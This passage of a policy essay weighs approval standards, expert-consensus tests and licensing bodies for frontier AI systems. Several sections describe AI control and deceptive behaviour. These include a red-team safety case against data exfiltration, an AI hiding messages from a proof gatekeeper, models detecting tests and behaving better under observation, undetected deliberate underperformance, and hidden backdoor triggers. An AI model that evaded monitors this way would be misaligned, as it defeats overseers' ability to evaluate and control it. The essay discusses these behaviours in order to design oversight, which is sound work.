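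Scher and colleagues, who proposed the strictest of the four designs, agree with ITIF that acting alone has limited value. They estimated that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They conclude that the halt has to cover every country, while ITIF concludes that there should be no ban. Six months could still be useful if negotiators were close to an agreement. Without an agreement, Chinese companies would soon have the most capable systems, and American licensing could not cover those companies.

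## What a developer would have to prove to get a license

To get a license, a developer has to convince the authority that its system is safe enough. The approval standard sets what the developer must show and how convincingly. The strictest proposals require a mathematical proof of safety, while the loosest require only that a system's expected benefits exceed its expected harm.

| Standard, strictest first | What the developer submits | How the authority checks it | Could a current system meet it? |
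|---|---|---|---|
| Safety guarantee | A safety specification, a model of the system's surroundings, and a proof | A program checks the proof; experts examine the specification and the model | Some software and narrow control systems; no general-purpose model |
| Numerical cap on risk | An estimated probability of a stated harm, with the data behind it | Officials redo the estimate and question its assumptions | Yes for frequent harms such as car crashes; not for catastrophes |
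| Safety case | A structured argument with evidence | Reviewers look for gaps and false assumptions | Developers can write one, but not yet with the rigor of aviation |
| Set tests | Scores on named tests | Officials or an outside laboratory repeat the tests | Yes, depending on the tests |
| Benefit against risk | Evidence of both | Officials weigh one against the other | Yes for low-risk systems; for frontier models nobody can measure the risk well enough to say |

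The order is approximate. For example, a cap that allows a 5 percent chance of disaster is looser than most safety cases, and test scores usually form part of a safety case. The table omits the scientific consensus called for in the 2025 Statement because that condition applies to the whole field rather than to a single applicant.

### Safety guarantees and their three parts

A safety guarantee is a mathematical proof, or a proved bound on probability, that a system will meet a written safety specification. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, use "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches that aim to produce one. They argue that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to supply such a guarantee, and that tests alone cannot provide it. The guarantee has three parts:

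- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

Suppose an AI system opens and closes the gates of a dam. The world model describes how rainfall and the position of the gates change the water level. The specification is that the water must never rise above a certain line. The verifier proves that no command the AI gives can break that rule, for any rainfall the world model allows. If a storm brings more rain than the model allows, the proof no longer applies.

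Dalrymple and colleagues grade the world model, the specification and the verifier by how much safety each would provide. A world model ranges from an opaque simulator learned from data to a description with a proved link to the laws of physics. A specification can be an English sentence that another AI interprets, or a formula in logic. Ordinary testing ranks near the bottom among verifiers because it gives no bound on what the testers missed.

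The proof is the easiest part for an authority to check. A proof checker can be a few hundred lines of code, and it rejects any invalid step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it therefore doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense while searching for a proof. Officials would not have to trust the developer or the AI that wrote the proof, so they would spend their time on the specification and the world model, which outsiders could also read and dispute.

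The AI can remain a black box. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the paper, describes the usual arrangement in a comment on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). A "gatekeeper" program stands between the AI and the world, and lets each proposed action through only if the AI submits a valid proof that the action meets the specification. A clever AI might still hide a message in its choice among several valid answers. Ammann, another co-author, suggests also requiring a proof that the answer is the only valid one, so that the AI can only give that answer or decline.

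In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark proposed banning artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds. He compared this to the ban on selling drugs without such evidence. The comparison is loose, since drug regulators accept side-effect rates measured in trials and do not require a proof.

### Objections and replies

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification, the branch of computer science that produces such proofs, on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This gave them a guarantee against bugs in the program, but not against a defective transistor or a failed landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts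 for about 20 percent of the failure risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50 to 40 percent.

The difficulty grows when the world model has to include people. Dalrymple and colleagues propose an AI that verifies, for any DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a set bound. Dickson replies that predicting precisely what a new virus would do to someone requires simulating the whole body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, said the proposal would require "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

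Ammann answers that a world model doesn't have to be exact as long as it errs on the safe side. For example, a model can correctly put a temperature below 50 degrees without giving the exact figure. For a virus, scientists could compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, and refuse to make any virus that might enter those cells. Ammann concedes that this is too hard at present and would rule out some helpful gene therapies. The comparison would also cover only one route to harm, since, as Dickson notes, someone could insert a dangerous sequence directly into a cell's DNA.

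Omohundro's version of the DNA example requires a much easier proof. A biosafety board lists the permitted sequences, and engineers prove that the synthesis machine cannot make anything else. Such a proof is at least conceivable because the engineers designed the machine. But it would not show that the listed sequences are harmless. The board would have to decide that by ordinary scientific judgment, so the proof would not cover the hardest part of the safety question.

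A small error in the world model can also add up. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound: if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy with a proof of safety stays safe for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a million and the system takes one step per second, the guaranteed probability is about 92 percent after a day but only about 7 percent after 30 days. This is one reason supporters suggest approving a system for short periods and verifying it again before each new one. They would also add a monitor that compares events with the world model's predictions and hands control to a simpler backup system when the two diverge. The monitor is useful even with a real guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the world model and the monitor checks whether the model still fits. One critic commenting on Ammann's post disagreed, arguing that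 a real guarantee would make a monitor pointless.

The same critic's stronger objection was that supporters say guarantees are necessary for powerful general AI but point to narrow, well-understood domains to show that they are feasible. Ammann largely accepts this limit on scope, and considers the approach promising for electrical grids and supply chains but not for chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally.

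This matters more for a licensing law than the dispute about biology, because most systems above a licensing threshold would be general models. If none of them can meet the approval standard, the law bans them all. Some supporters of a prohibition would be content with that, but a legislature that intends it should say so. Otherwise, companies might spend years preparing applications that cannot succeed.

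### Proofs about code and proofs about effects

The work of writing proofs used to be a further objection, but that objection is now much weaker. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In 2025, off-the-shelf language models could write a program with a valid proof for 27 percent of a set of problems in Lean and 82 percent in Dafny, two programming languages with built-in proof checking, according to the newsletter *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2025). In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found.

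EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs about small test programs that feed data into a library. Each proof shows that, for any input under 64 megabytes, the program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all.

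These proofs have the three parts that Dalrymple and colleagues call for. The world model is a formal description of a RISC-V processor running Linux, the specification is a list of the ways the program must not fail, and the verifier is a proof checker. All three are manageable because people designed the processor and the operating system, and a crash has an exact definition. Proving that a system won't harm people is harder because harm has no such definition and nobody designed the economy or the human body from a written plan.

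A language model also runs as a program, so someone could try to prove that the program never crashes. That proof would hold even if the model wrote instructions for making a nerve agent. To rule out such instructions, the specification would have to describe every text that could help someone poison people, and the world model would have to predict what readers would do with each text.

In some cases researchers can turn what a model has learned into ordinary code. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool extracted its method as a Python program, and the researchers proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. Tegmark called this a toy example. The proof was possible because addition has an agreed definition, which good medical advice lacks.

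A licensing authority could still require software proofs for the programs that surround a model, such as the sandbox that keeps it off the internet or the system that shuts it down. Dalrymple and colleagues list similar near-term uses, including login systems that nobody can enter without the right credentials and AI chips that stop working after a set time. Given Claude's results, requiring proofs for some containment software may already be realistic. They would reduce the number of ways a model could escape through a software bug, but they would not show that the model is safe to talk to.

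### A numerical cap on risk

An authority can instead set a maximum probability for a stated harm and let the developer choose how to show that it meets the limit. For instance, aircraft certifiers expect a system to fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion flight hours. AI developers tend to avoid such numbers in their own policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires that the risks of a highly capable model be "sufficiently minimized" before release, which lets the company decide what is sufficient.

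The most direct evidence for a low failure rate is a long record without failures. If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A developer can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any p that would make such a record less than 5 percent likely. The highest remaining value of p is approximately

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

To show with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in a million trials, a developer needs about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million. Dalrymple and colleagues write that a million miles without intervention suggests a self-driving car fails less than once per million miles. At the same confidence level, that record shows only that the car fails less than about three times per million miles. A car that averaged one failure per million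 miles would still have a 37 percent chance of driving a million miles without failing.

Three million trials are feasible for software. If each trial is a task that takes an AI agent an hour, 10,000 copies could finish in less than two weeks. But one failure in a million may be too many for a popular product. At that rate, a chatbot that handles a billion conversations a day would fail 1,000 times a day, which might be tolerable if the failures were spelling mistakes but not if they were help with weapons.

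For a catastrophe, one trial is the whole period of use under the license, because the authority wants to know the chance that the system causes a disaster at any time in that period. A developer can't run thousands of such trials and count the disasters, so it has to build up the estimate from smaller failures. Engineers often do this with a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that would lead to an accident.

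Suppose a disaster requires two monitors to miss the same attack, and each misses one attack in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both miss one attack in a million. If the second monitor misses a tenth of the attacks that get past the first, both miss one in 10,000, 100 times as often. Independence is doubtful when both monitors are language models with similar training data, so the developer would have to test the monitors together.

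The authority also has to consider how many licenses it grants. Suppose it issues fifty, each with a 0.1 percent chance of leading to a catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9 percent

With 500 licenses, the chance that at least one system fails is about 39 percent. That chance would be lower if most of the risk came from a hidden flaw the systems shared, but then many of them might fail together.

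A cap on each license therefore doesn't limit the total risk unless the law also limits the number of licenses or sets a maximum total risk for the authority to divide among applicants. To keep the total for fifty licenses at 0.1 percent, each could carry a risk of only about one in 50,000. No developer of a frontier model could support such a number with data today, so an applicant's estimate would rest mostly on expert judgment.

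### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer states a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. The developer also has to write down assumptions it might otherwise leave unstated, and the authority doesn't have to rely on a single number.

Tomek Korbak and colleagues outlined such an argument in *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (2025). Their example is an AI agent that works inside an AI company, and the main claim is that it will not smuggle out sensitive data. The evidence comes from an exercise in which a "red team" playing the attacker builds versions of the model that deliberately try to steal data, while the company uses its monitoring to try to stop them. The argument depends on three claims: the red team got the model to try as skillfully as it could,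 the monitoring works at least as well in real use as in the exercise, and the company extrapolates cautiously from the results. The argument doesn't require the agent to be well-behaved, so the agent couldn't get approval by acting obedient during tests.

OpenAI began working toward safety cases in 2026. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) proposed that developers should need structured safety documents much earlier than release, before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) followed in November, with reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and again before public release. During research, the company mainly contains the model in a sandbox. When staff start using it, the company tests its alignment and watches its behavior closely. At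 public release, the company adds protections against misuse at scale.

These reviews are internal, so they are not licenses. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. A developer could submit a safety case for a current frontier model, but a demanding reviewer would probably find weak evidence for several of its claims. If a safety case depends on ten independent claims, each 95 percent likely to be true, the probability that all ten are true is only about 60 percent.

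Another problem is that the company writing the argument has a motive to conclude that its system is safe, because it wants the license. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case missed the danger, partly because they assumed the plane was safe. An authority could reduce this bias by paying an independent team to argue that the system is dangerous, and by refusing the license if the developer can't answer the team's arguments.

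### Set tests and models that recognize them

Under the next standard, the developer only has to pass tests that the authority has chosen in advance. The model might have to refuse a set of dangerous requests, or score below a limit on questions about making pathogens. This is quick and treats applicants alike, and many current models could pass if the tests were easy enough. Choosing the tests and the pass mark is the difficult part. OpenAI has proposed shared checks that laboratories would have to pass before building more capable AI, starting with how well people can monitor a model. But the proposal leaves open what would count as passing, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary on ai-today.org. Developers may also pass by trying repeatedly, as applicants in other industries have done.

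Passing a test shows only that the testers did not find a failure. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI and outside experts examined the technology behind ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They add that someone who tampers with a model can hide a trigger so well that finding it is as hard as breaking a code.

Tests are even less informative when the system can recognize them. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust properly only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model may learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it.

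Researchers reported in 2025 that leading models could often tell tests from real use. Some models wrote in their reasoning that someone was probably testing them, and some behaved better when they thought so. Evidence from 2026 also showed a model doing worse work on certain kinds of task without saying so, and monitoring mostly missed it. A model that did this on a test of dangerous abilities would look safer than it is.

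Suppose the model in the earlier calculation recognizes 90 percent of its three million trials as tests and behaves perfectly in those. Only the other 300,000 trials give any information about real use, so the developer has shown a failure rate below one in 100,000 instead of one in a million. If the model recognizes every trial, the developer has shown nothing about how it behaves when it believes nobody is testing it.

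Testers can partly address this by replaying real users' requests, which are harder to recognize as tests, or by briefly training the model on a dangerous task to bring out abilities it may be hiding. They can also weaken the internal signals that seem to accompany recognizing a test and see whether the model's behavior changes. These methods improve the evidence, but none establishes how much could remain hidden. This strengthens the case for the earlier rule that a failed test should block approval but a pass should not guarantee it. A gatekeeper and the kind of argument Korbak and colleagues sketch depend less on the model's honesty, because they are meant to work even if the model is trying to cause harm.

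### Weighing benefit against risk

The loosest standard asks whether approval does more good than harm on average, much as regulators weigh a new drug. Let B be the benefit of approving a system, L the loss in a catastrophe and p the probability of that catastrophe. Approval pays only if B is greater than p × L, that is, if

p < B ÷ L

Suppose a model would bring $10 billion of benefits, and a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, somewhat less than the world produces in a year. The benefits would outweigh the expected cost of a catastrophe only if its probability were below one in 10,000. A risk of 0.1 percent would be ten times too high. If the catastrophe killed everyone, and officials valued each of eight billion lives at a modest $1 million, the limit would be about one in 800,000.

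The standard is loose because the formula sets no fixed limit on risk. An applicant who claims $100 billion of benefits instead of $10 billion can get ten times the risk approved, and forecasts of economic benefit are easy to inflate. The value of p is just as open to dispute, for the same reasons that a numerical cap is hard to apply. Drug regulators have an easier task because they can count outcomes in trials and the patients who bear most of the risk also get the benefit. With a dangerous AI system, the developer and its customers would get much of the benefit, while people who never used it could bear most of the loss.

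The formula also compares approval with permanent refusal, although an authority can usually wait. Suppose the chance of catastrophe in the example is six in 100,000. The expected loss is then $6 billion, so the model passes the test because approving it now would be worth $4 billion on balance. But if another year of safety work would halve the risk and the delay would cost $2 billion of benefits, approving the model a year later would be worth $5 billion, and waiting would be the better decision.

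## Scientific consensus as the condition for approval

A developer can apply for a license under any of the standards above, because each one tests a single system. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence would instead keep the prohibition for everyone until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will build superintelligence safely and controllably. A legislature that enacted this condition would have to decide how to tell when researchers have reached that consensus.

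Researchers can agree without being reassured. If all of them put the chance of losing control of a system at 50 percent, they would agree perfectly, and the system would still be far too dangerous to approve. A usable definition therefore needs a limit on risk as well as a measure of agreement, for instance:

(members of group G who put the risk below r) ÷ (all members of G) ≥ s

A law might set r at 1 percent and s at 90 percent. It would also have to specify the harm, the period and who belongs to G. The choice of G can determine the result. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, audience members put the chance of AI causing human extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5 percent on average. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a mean of 16.2 percent.

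### Four ways to measure agreement

| Method | Who counts as an expert | Conflicts of interest | Who declares the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of researchers | Anyone who meets a fixed test, such as publishing at leading conferences | Usually no exclusions, but surveyors can report industry answers separately | Nobody, unless a law says which figure is enough |
| Assessment body, such as the UN's climate panel (IPCC) | Scientists whom governments and observer organizations nominate and the panel's bureau selects | Authors disclose their interests, and a committee reviews them | Government delegates, who approve the summary line by line |
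| National academy report | A committee that the academy appoints | In the US, no member may have a relevant conflict unless it is unavoidable and the academy discloses it | The committee, after outside review |
| Supermajority vote | People whom a minister or agency appoints | Whatever the statute says | The chair, by counting votes |

A survey is the hardest measure of consensus to pack with people who favor one answer, because nobody picks the respondents one by one. In 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in top-tier AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). About 15 percent of the people they contacted took part. If 90 percent of respondents in a survey with that response rate called a system controllable, the true share in the field could be anywhere from 13.5 percent (if all the non-respondents disagreed)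 to 98.5 percent (if they all agreed). Grace and colleagues checked whether some groups were more likely to respond than others, which makes the extremes implausible but can't rule out a smaller bias. Researchers can also publish in machine learning without having studied how to control AI systems.

The IPCC assesses published research and attaches graded terms to its conclusions, so readers can see how agreement changes over time. In 1995 it reported a "discernible" human influence on climate. In 2007 it considered it "very likely", meaning at least 90 percent, that humans had caused most of the recent warming, and in 2021 it called human influence unequivocal. Governments approve each line of the summary, which makes it hard for them to disown later but also lets a government with an interest in the outcome press for softer wording.

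AI has a similar body with looser ties to governments. For the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one member of an advisory panel, but the more than 100 experts who contributed had full discretion over the content. The experts aim to inform policy and make no specific recommendations, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Governments would have to change that mandate before the group could declare that a condition for lifting a ban had been met.

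An academy can report within a year or two, but its "consensus" is the agreement of one committee, often fewer than two dozen people, mostly from one country. A voting panel is even smaller. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, decides whether substances cause cancer by using such panels, whose members vote if they can't agree. In March 2015, a panel of 17 experts classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic. Eight months later, the European Food Safety Authority concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer in people. The two bodies had considered partly different studies and asked somewhat different questions, so a statute that relied on an expert panel would have to specify both the question and the evidence to be considered.

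### How divided researchers are

The newest large studies survey different groups and ask different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which had about 340 experts when it started in 2025, and published the panel's risk estimates in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a study in which a University College London team asked an open question.

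| Study | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 1,321 of the 2,778 researchers | Probability that AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | LEAP experts | Probability by 2100 of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
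| Saeri and colleagues, 2026 | 272 experts | Probability of catastrophic outcomes within five years, for each of 24 kinds of risk | At least 10% for 18 of the 24 |
| Responsible AI UK | More than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries | "What worries you most about AI?" | Mostly concerns other than existential threats |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from different definitions of catastrophe. According to the University of Queensland (2026), Saeri and colleagues count a loss of more than $100 billion, more than a million deaths, or a global collapse of democracy as a catastrophe. The threshold in the LEAP question is hundreds of millions of deaths. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same panel about an AI-driven event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by 2050, the median estimate rose to 62 percent. Answers to the open question are the weakest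 evidence of views on control, since a researcher can worry most about misinformation and still doubt that anyone could contain a superintelligence.

Better definitions would not remove all the disagreement. In the 2023 survey, the mean was three times the median because a minority gave very high numbers. Scher and colleagues also cite its finding that 38 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Even if a law set r as high as 10 percent, only 62 percent of those researchers would have been below it, too few to meet a 90 percent requirement. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* reports that Bengio's group also found that experts differ widely on how likely a loss of control is.

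Scher and colleagues claim a "broad consensus" in the field that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat that people should address. The surveys are compatible with that, since a 5 percent chance of extinction is a significant threat. But consensus that a danger exists supports imposing a ban, while lifting one would require consensus that developers had dealt with the danger. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping frontier development. That result is also better evidence of support for restrictions than of what would end them.

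None of these studies examined whether a particular system was controllable, and researchers may not yet have a good way to find out. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that the field lacks even clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes when AI systems design their successors. In July 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) listed assessing loss-of-control risk among the subjects still needing research.

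Bringing experts together does not necessarily produce consensus. Rose Hadshar describes a four-stage tournament on existential risk in 2022, in which 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, took part for months. At the end, the median expert still put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38 percent.

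Whoever runs an official survey would also have to report the results accurately. According to a reader's comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute had presented 23 percent as the probability of rapid AI progress, when the experts had predicted what share of their fellow panelists would describe progress as rapid. The institute corrected its text, but if a law had depended on the figure, a company might have started training before the correction.

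### What happened to "broad societal consensus" in gene editing

Scientists have previously made consensus a condition for using a technology. In December 2015, American, British and Chinese academies held a summit in Washington on human gene editing. The most disputed use was heritable editing, which changes sperm, eggs or embryos in ways that later generations can inherit. In the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), the summit's twelve-member organizing committee wrote that any clinical use of heritable editing would be irresponsible "unless and until" researchers had resolved the safety and efficacy issues and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application".

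The committee said no proposed use met these conditions. It did not say how to measure consensus or who could decide it had been reached, though it wanted regular reviews and an international forum that included patients, faith leaders and members of the public. The condition came from the committee itself, and the Center for Genetics and Society's *Human gene editing is a social and political matter* notes that the organizers had not designed the summit to produce consensus among its participants.

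At the summit, the US academies also began a year-long study, according to the Innovative Genomics Institute's *International Summit on Human Gene Editing*. Its report, *Human Genome Editing*, came out in February 2017 and dropped the requirement for societal consensus, which had lasted 14 months. The study committee wrote that clinical trials of heritable editing might be permissible for serious diseases if there was no reasonable alternative, good evidence on risks, strict oversight and follow-up over several generations. The public would have a continuing say in reassessing risks and benefits.

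In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. He reportedly cited the 2017 report in support of his project. But the project also broke the report's criteria, since doctors could already prevent a father from passing on HIV by washing his sperm, so the births aren't evidence that the old condition would have stopped him. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

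The announcement came just before a second summit, in Hong Kong. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) recalled the 2015 verdict and condemned He's work, but added that it was time to define a responsible pathway toward clinical trials. Four members of the 2015 committee (Eric Lander, Françoise Baylis, Paul Berg and Ernst-Ludwig Winnacker) objected to this shift. In March 2019, they and 14 colleagues called in *Nature* for a temporary global moratorium. Once it ended, a country could allow a particular use only if, among other conditions, its own authorities judged that there was broad societal consensus within the country.

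Later official statements did not adopt this. In 2020, an international commission of the US academies and the Royal Society set out in detail how accurate editing would have to be and which diseases might come first. On the social side, it asked for "extensive societal dialogue" before a country decided whether to allow it. The organizers of the third summit, in London in 2023, called heritable editing "unacceptable at this time" and said public debate was important for deciding whether anyone should use it.

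The change clarified the safety half of the condition but weakened the social half. People who see it as clarification can say that the 2015 condition contained nothing anyone could check, while the later criteria are specific enough for an ethics board to apply and leave the political decision to governments that answer to voters. But under the later criteria, a country can hold an extensive dialogue, find that most people object, and go ahead anyway. Nobody had shown in 2017 that society had come to agree, so new evidence did not justify the change.

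It has made little practical difference so far, partly because the statements never had legal force. In the United States, the effective barrier is a clause in a spending law that stops the FDA from considering applications to start pregnancies with edited embryos. Congress first passed the clause in late 2015 and has repeatedly renewed it.

### A condition that may never be met

Critics of a consensus condition can argue that it makes the ban permanent. Nobody can safely build a superintelligence to find out whether people can control it, so the evidence would have to come from weaker systems. Some researchers could always reply that this evidence doesn't apply to a superintelligence.

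A numerical definition of consensus partly answers this objection, because a few holdouts can't block a 90 percent majority. The IPCC's history shows that a divided field can come to agree, but that took about 25 years, and climate scientists were measuring something already happening. Supporters of a ban reply that if most experts still doubt, after decades of work, that a machine is controllable, developers shouldn't build it. In that case, they argue, the ban continues because the knowledge is missing. This reply is convincing if the danger is extinction, but less so to someone who puts the risk at a fraction of a percent and expects superintelligence to cure most diseases.

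A legislature could make the condition easier to meet by requiring consensus on smaller steps. Researchers might agree that a control method works for systems trained with up to ten times today's compute long before they agree about superintelligence in general. The gene-editing case gives supporters of a ban a reason to want this too, because the committee there dropped a condition that could not be measured. A demanding condition that experts could test might have lasted longer.

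### Consensus that somebody has paid for

The opposite worry is that companies will produce the consensus they need. They employ many of the people who know the strongest models best, and they fund university research. Even an honest majority can look larger than it is. Suppose 60 percent of a field think a system is controllable, and a law requires 12 votes on a panel of 15. A randomly drawn panel would reach 12 about 9 percent of the time. If an official first fills five seats with people certain to vote yes and draws the other ten at random, the chance rises to 38 percent. If a new random panel votes every year for five years, the chance that at least one approves is about the same. Requiring approval from two separate random panels would reduce the chance to below 1 percent.

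The cancer agency partly addresses conflicts of interest by letting specialists who have them share what they know but not take part in the classification. An AI panel could draw on company researchers' knowledge under the same rule.

A consensus condition also makes a company's task harder than it was in earlier disputes. Tobacco companies needed only enough friendly scientists to maintain doubt and delay regulation, whereas a developer facing a ban would have to remove doubt across most of a field. Company researchers also don't always take the side that suits their employers. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies warned that capabilities might outrun "our ability to understand or control the resulting systems".

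Such warnings can also serve a company's interests. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) raises the question of whether the chief executives who called for a slowdown in September were making a "strategic retreat". A leading company might well want a ban to continue if the ban kept rivals from catching up. Conflict-of-interest rules should therefore cover people who would profit from a refusal as well as those who would profit from approval.

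### Testing for public buy-in

The Statement's second condition is "strong public buy-in". Its organizers had polling from the start, and the blogger thezvi reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that 64 percent agreed with the Statement and 5 percent supported the status quo. A year later, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64 percent of Americans called AI development too fast, 27 percent about right and 8 percent too slow.

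The wording of poll questions also matters here. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compared five national polls from 2026 that each asked the question differently. Between 55 and 77 percent of respondents said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. In AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters, a majority preferred measures for safe deployment to an outright ban. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, interprets November's local votes against data centers as support for a pause on AI itself. This interpretation is generous, because voters were also thinking about electricity bills and water use.

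All of this polling measures support for restrictions. To show buy-in for lifting a ban, officials would need people to say yes to a specific proposal, and a fall in the number who say "too fast" would not be enough. A law could require, for example, 60 percent support in three polls six months apart, with wording fixed in advance and a second version of each question to check that rephrasing doesn't change the result. Polls are cheap to repeat, but many respondents will have thought about the subject for less than a minute.

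Ireland used a slower method to change its abortion law. A Citizens' Assembly of 99 randomly chosen people heard evidence over several months and recommended changing the constitution. Voters approved a change in a 2018 referendum by 66 percent to 34. The United States has no procedure for a national referendum, so an American law would have to combine an assembly or polls with a vote in Congress, perhaps by a supermajority.

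A national vote cannot show whether people in other countries accept the risk. One signatory of the Statement explains in *The Perpetual Technological Cage* that they signed because, without a global consensus, everyone would share the risks of superintelligence but not the benefits. A treaty could require each member country to test public support, but a government that controls its press and pollsters could report any result it liked.

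## Who would grant the licenses

Whatever the approval standard, someone has to certify that a developer has met it. This could be a government department, an independent agency, private firms licensed by the state, or an international body.

| | Government department | Independent agency | Licensed private verifiers | International body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | President or a cabinet secretary picks the head | President nominates and Senate confirms several heads for fixed terms | Owners pick the managers; the state licenses the firm | Member governments |
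| Expertise | Staff on government pay | Staff on government pay | Staff at market salaries | Staff from member countries |
| Funding | Annual vote of the legislature | Often fees from license holders | Fees from the developers they examine | Contributions from members |
| Main threat to independence | Orders from above | Dismissals and empty seats | Fear of losing a client | Bargains between governments |
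| Appeal | Agency hearing, then the courts | Agency hearing, then the courts | To the authority that licenses the verifier | None, unless the treaty creates a tribunal |
| Missed deadline | The law must say whether silence means yes or no | The same | The developer waits or hires a faster firm | The treaty must say |

### The Commerce Department

Congress has mostly looked to the Commerce Department. In December 2024, Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced a bill to create an AI Safety Review Office there. Developers of the largest models would have needed the office's clearance before deployment, and the office could have refused a model with weak safeguards against biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber misuse. The bill died when that Congress ended a few weeks later.

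The Commerce Department already has a testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created CAISI in its present form, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, so a later secretary could presumably close it. A House discussion draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have written the center into law with a director appointed by the secretary (DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Such a director would find it hard to refuse a model that the secretary wanted approved. Commerce also exists partly to promote American business. A bill from July 2026 would instead let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm" (Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*). That department has less reason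 to promote AI sales, but the president can fire its secretary too.

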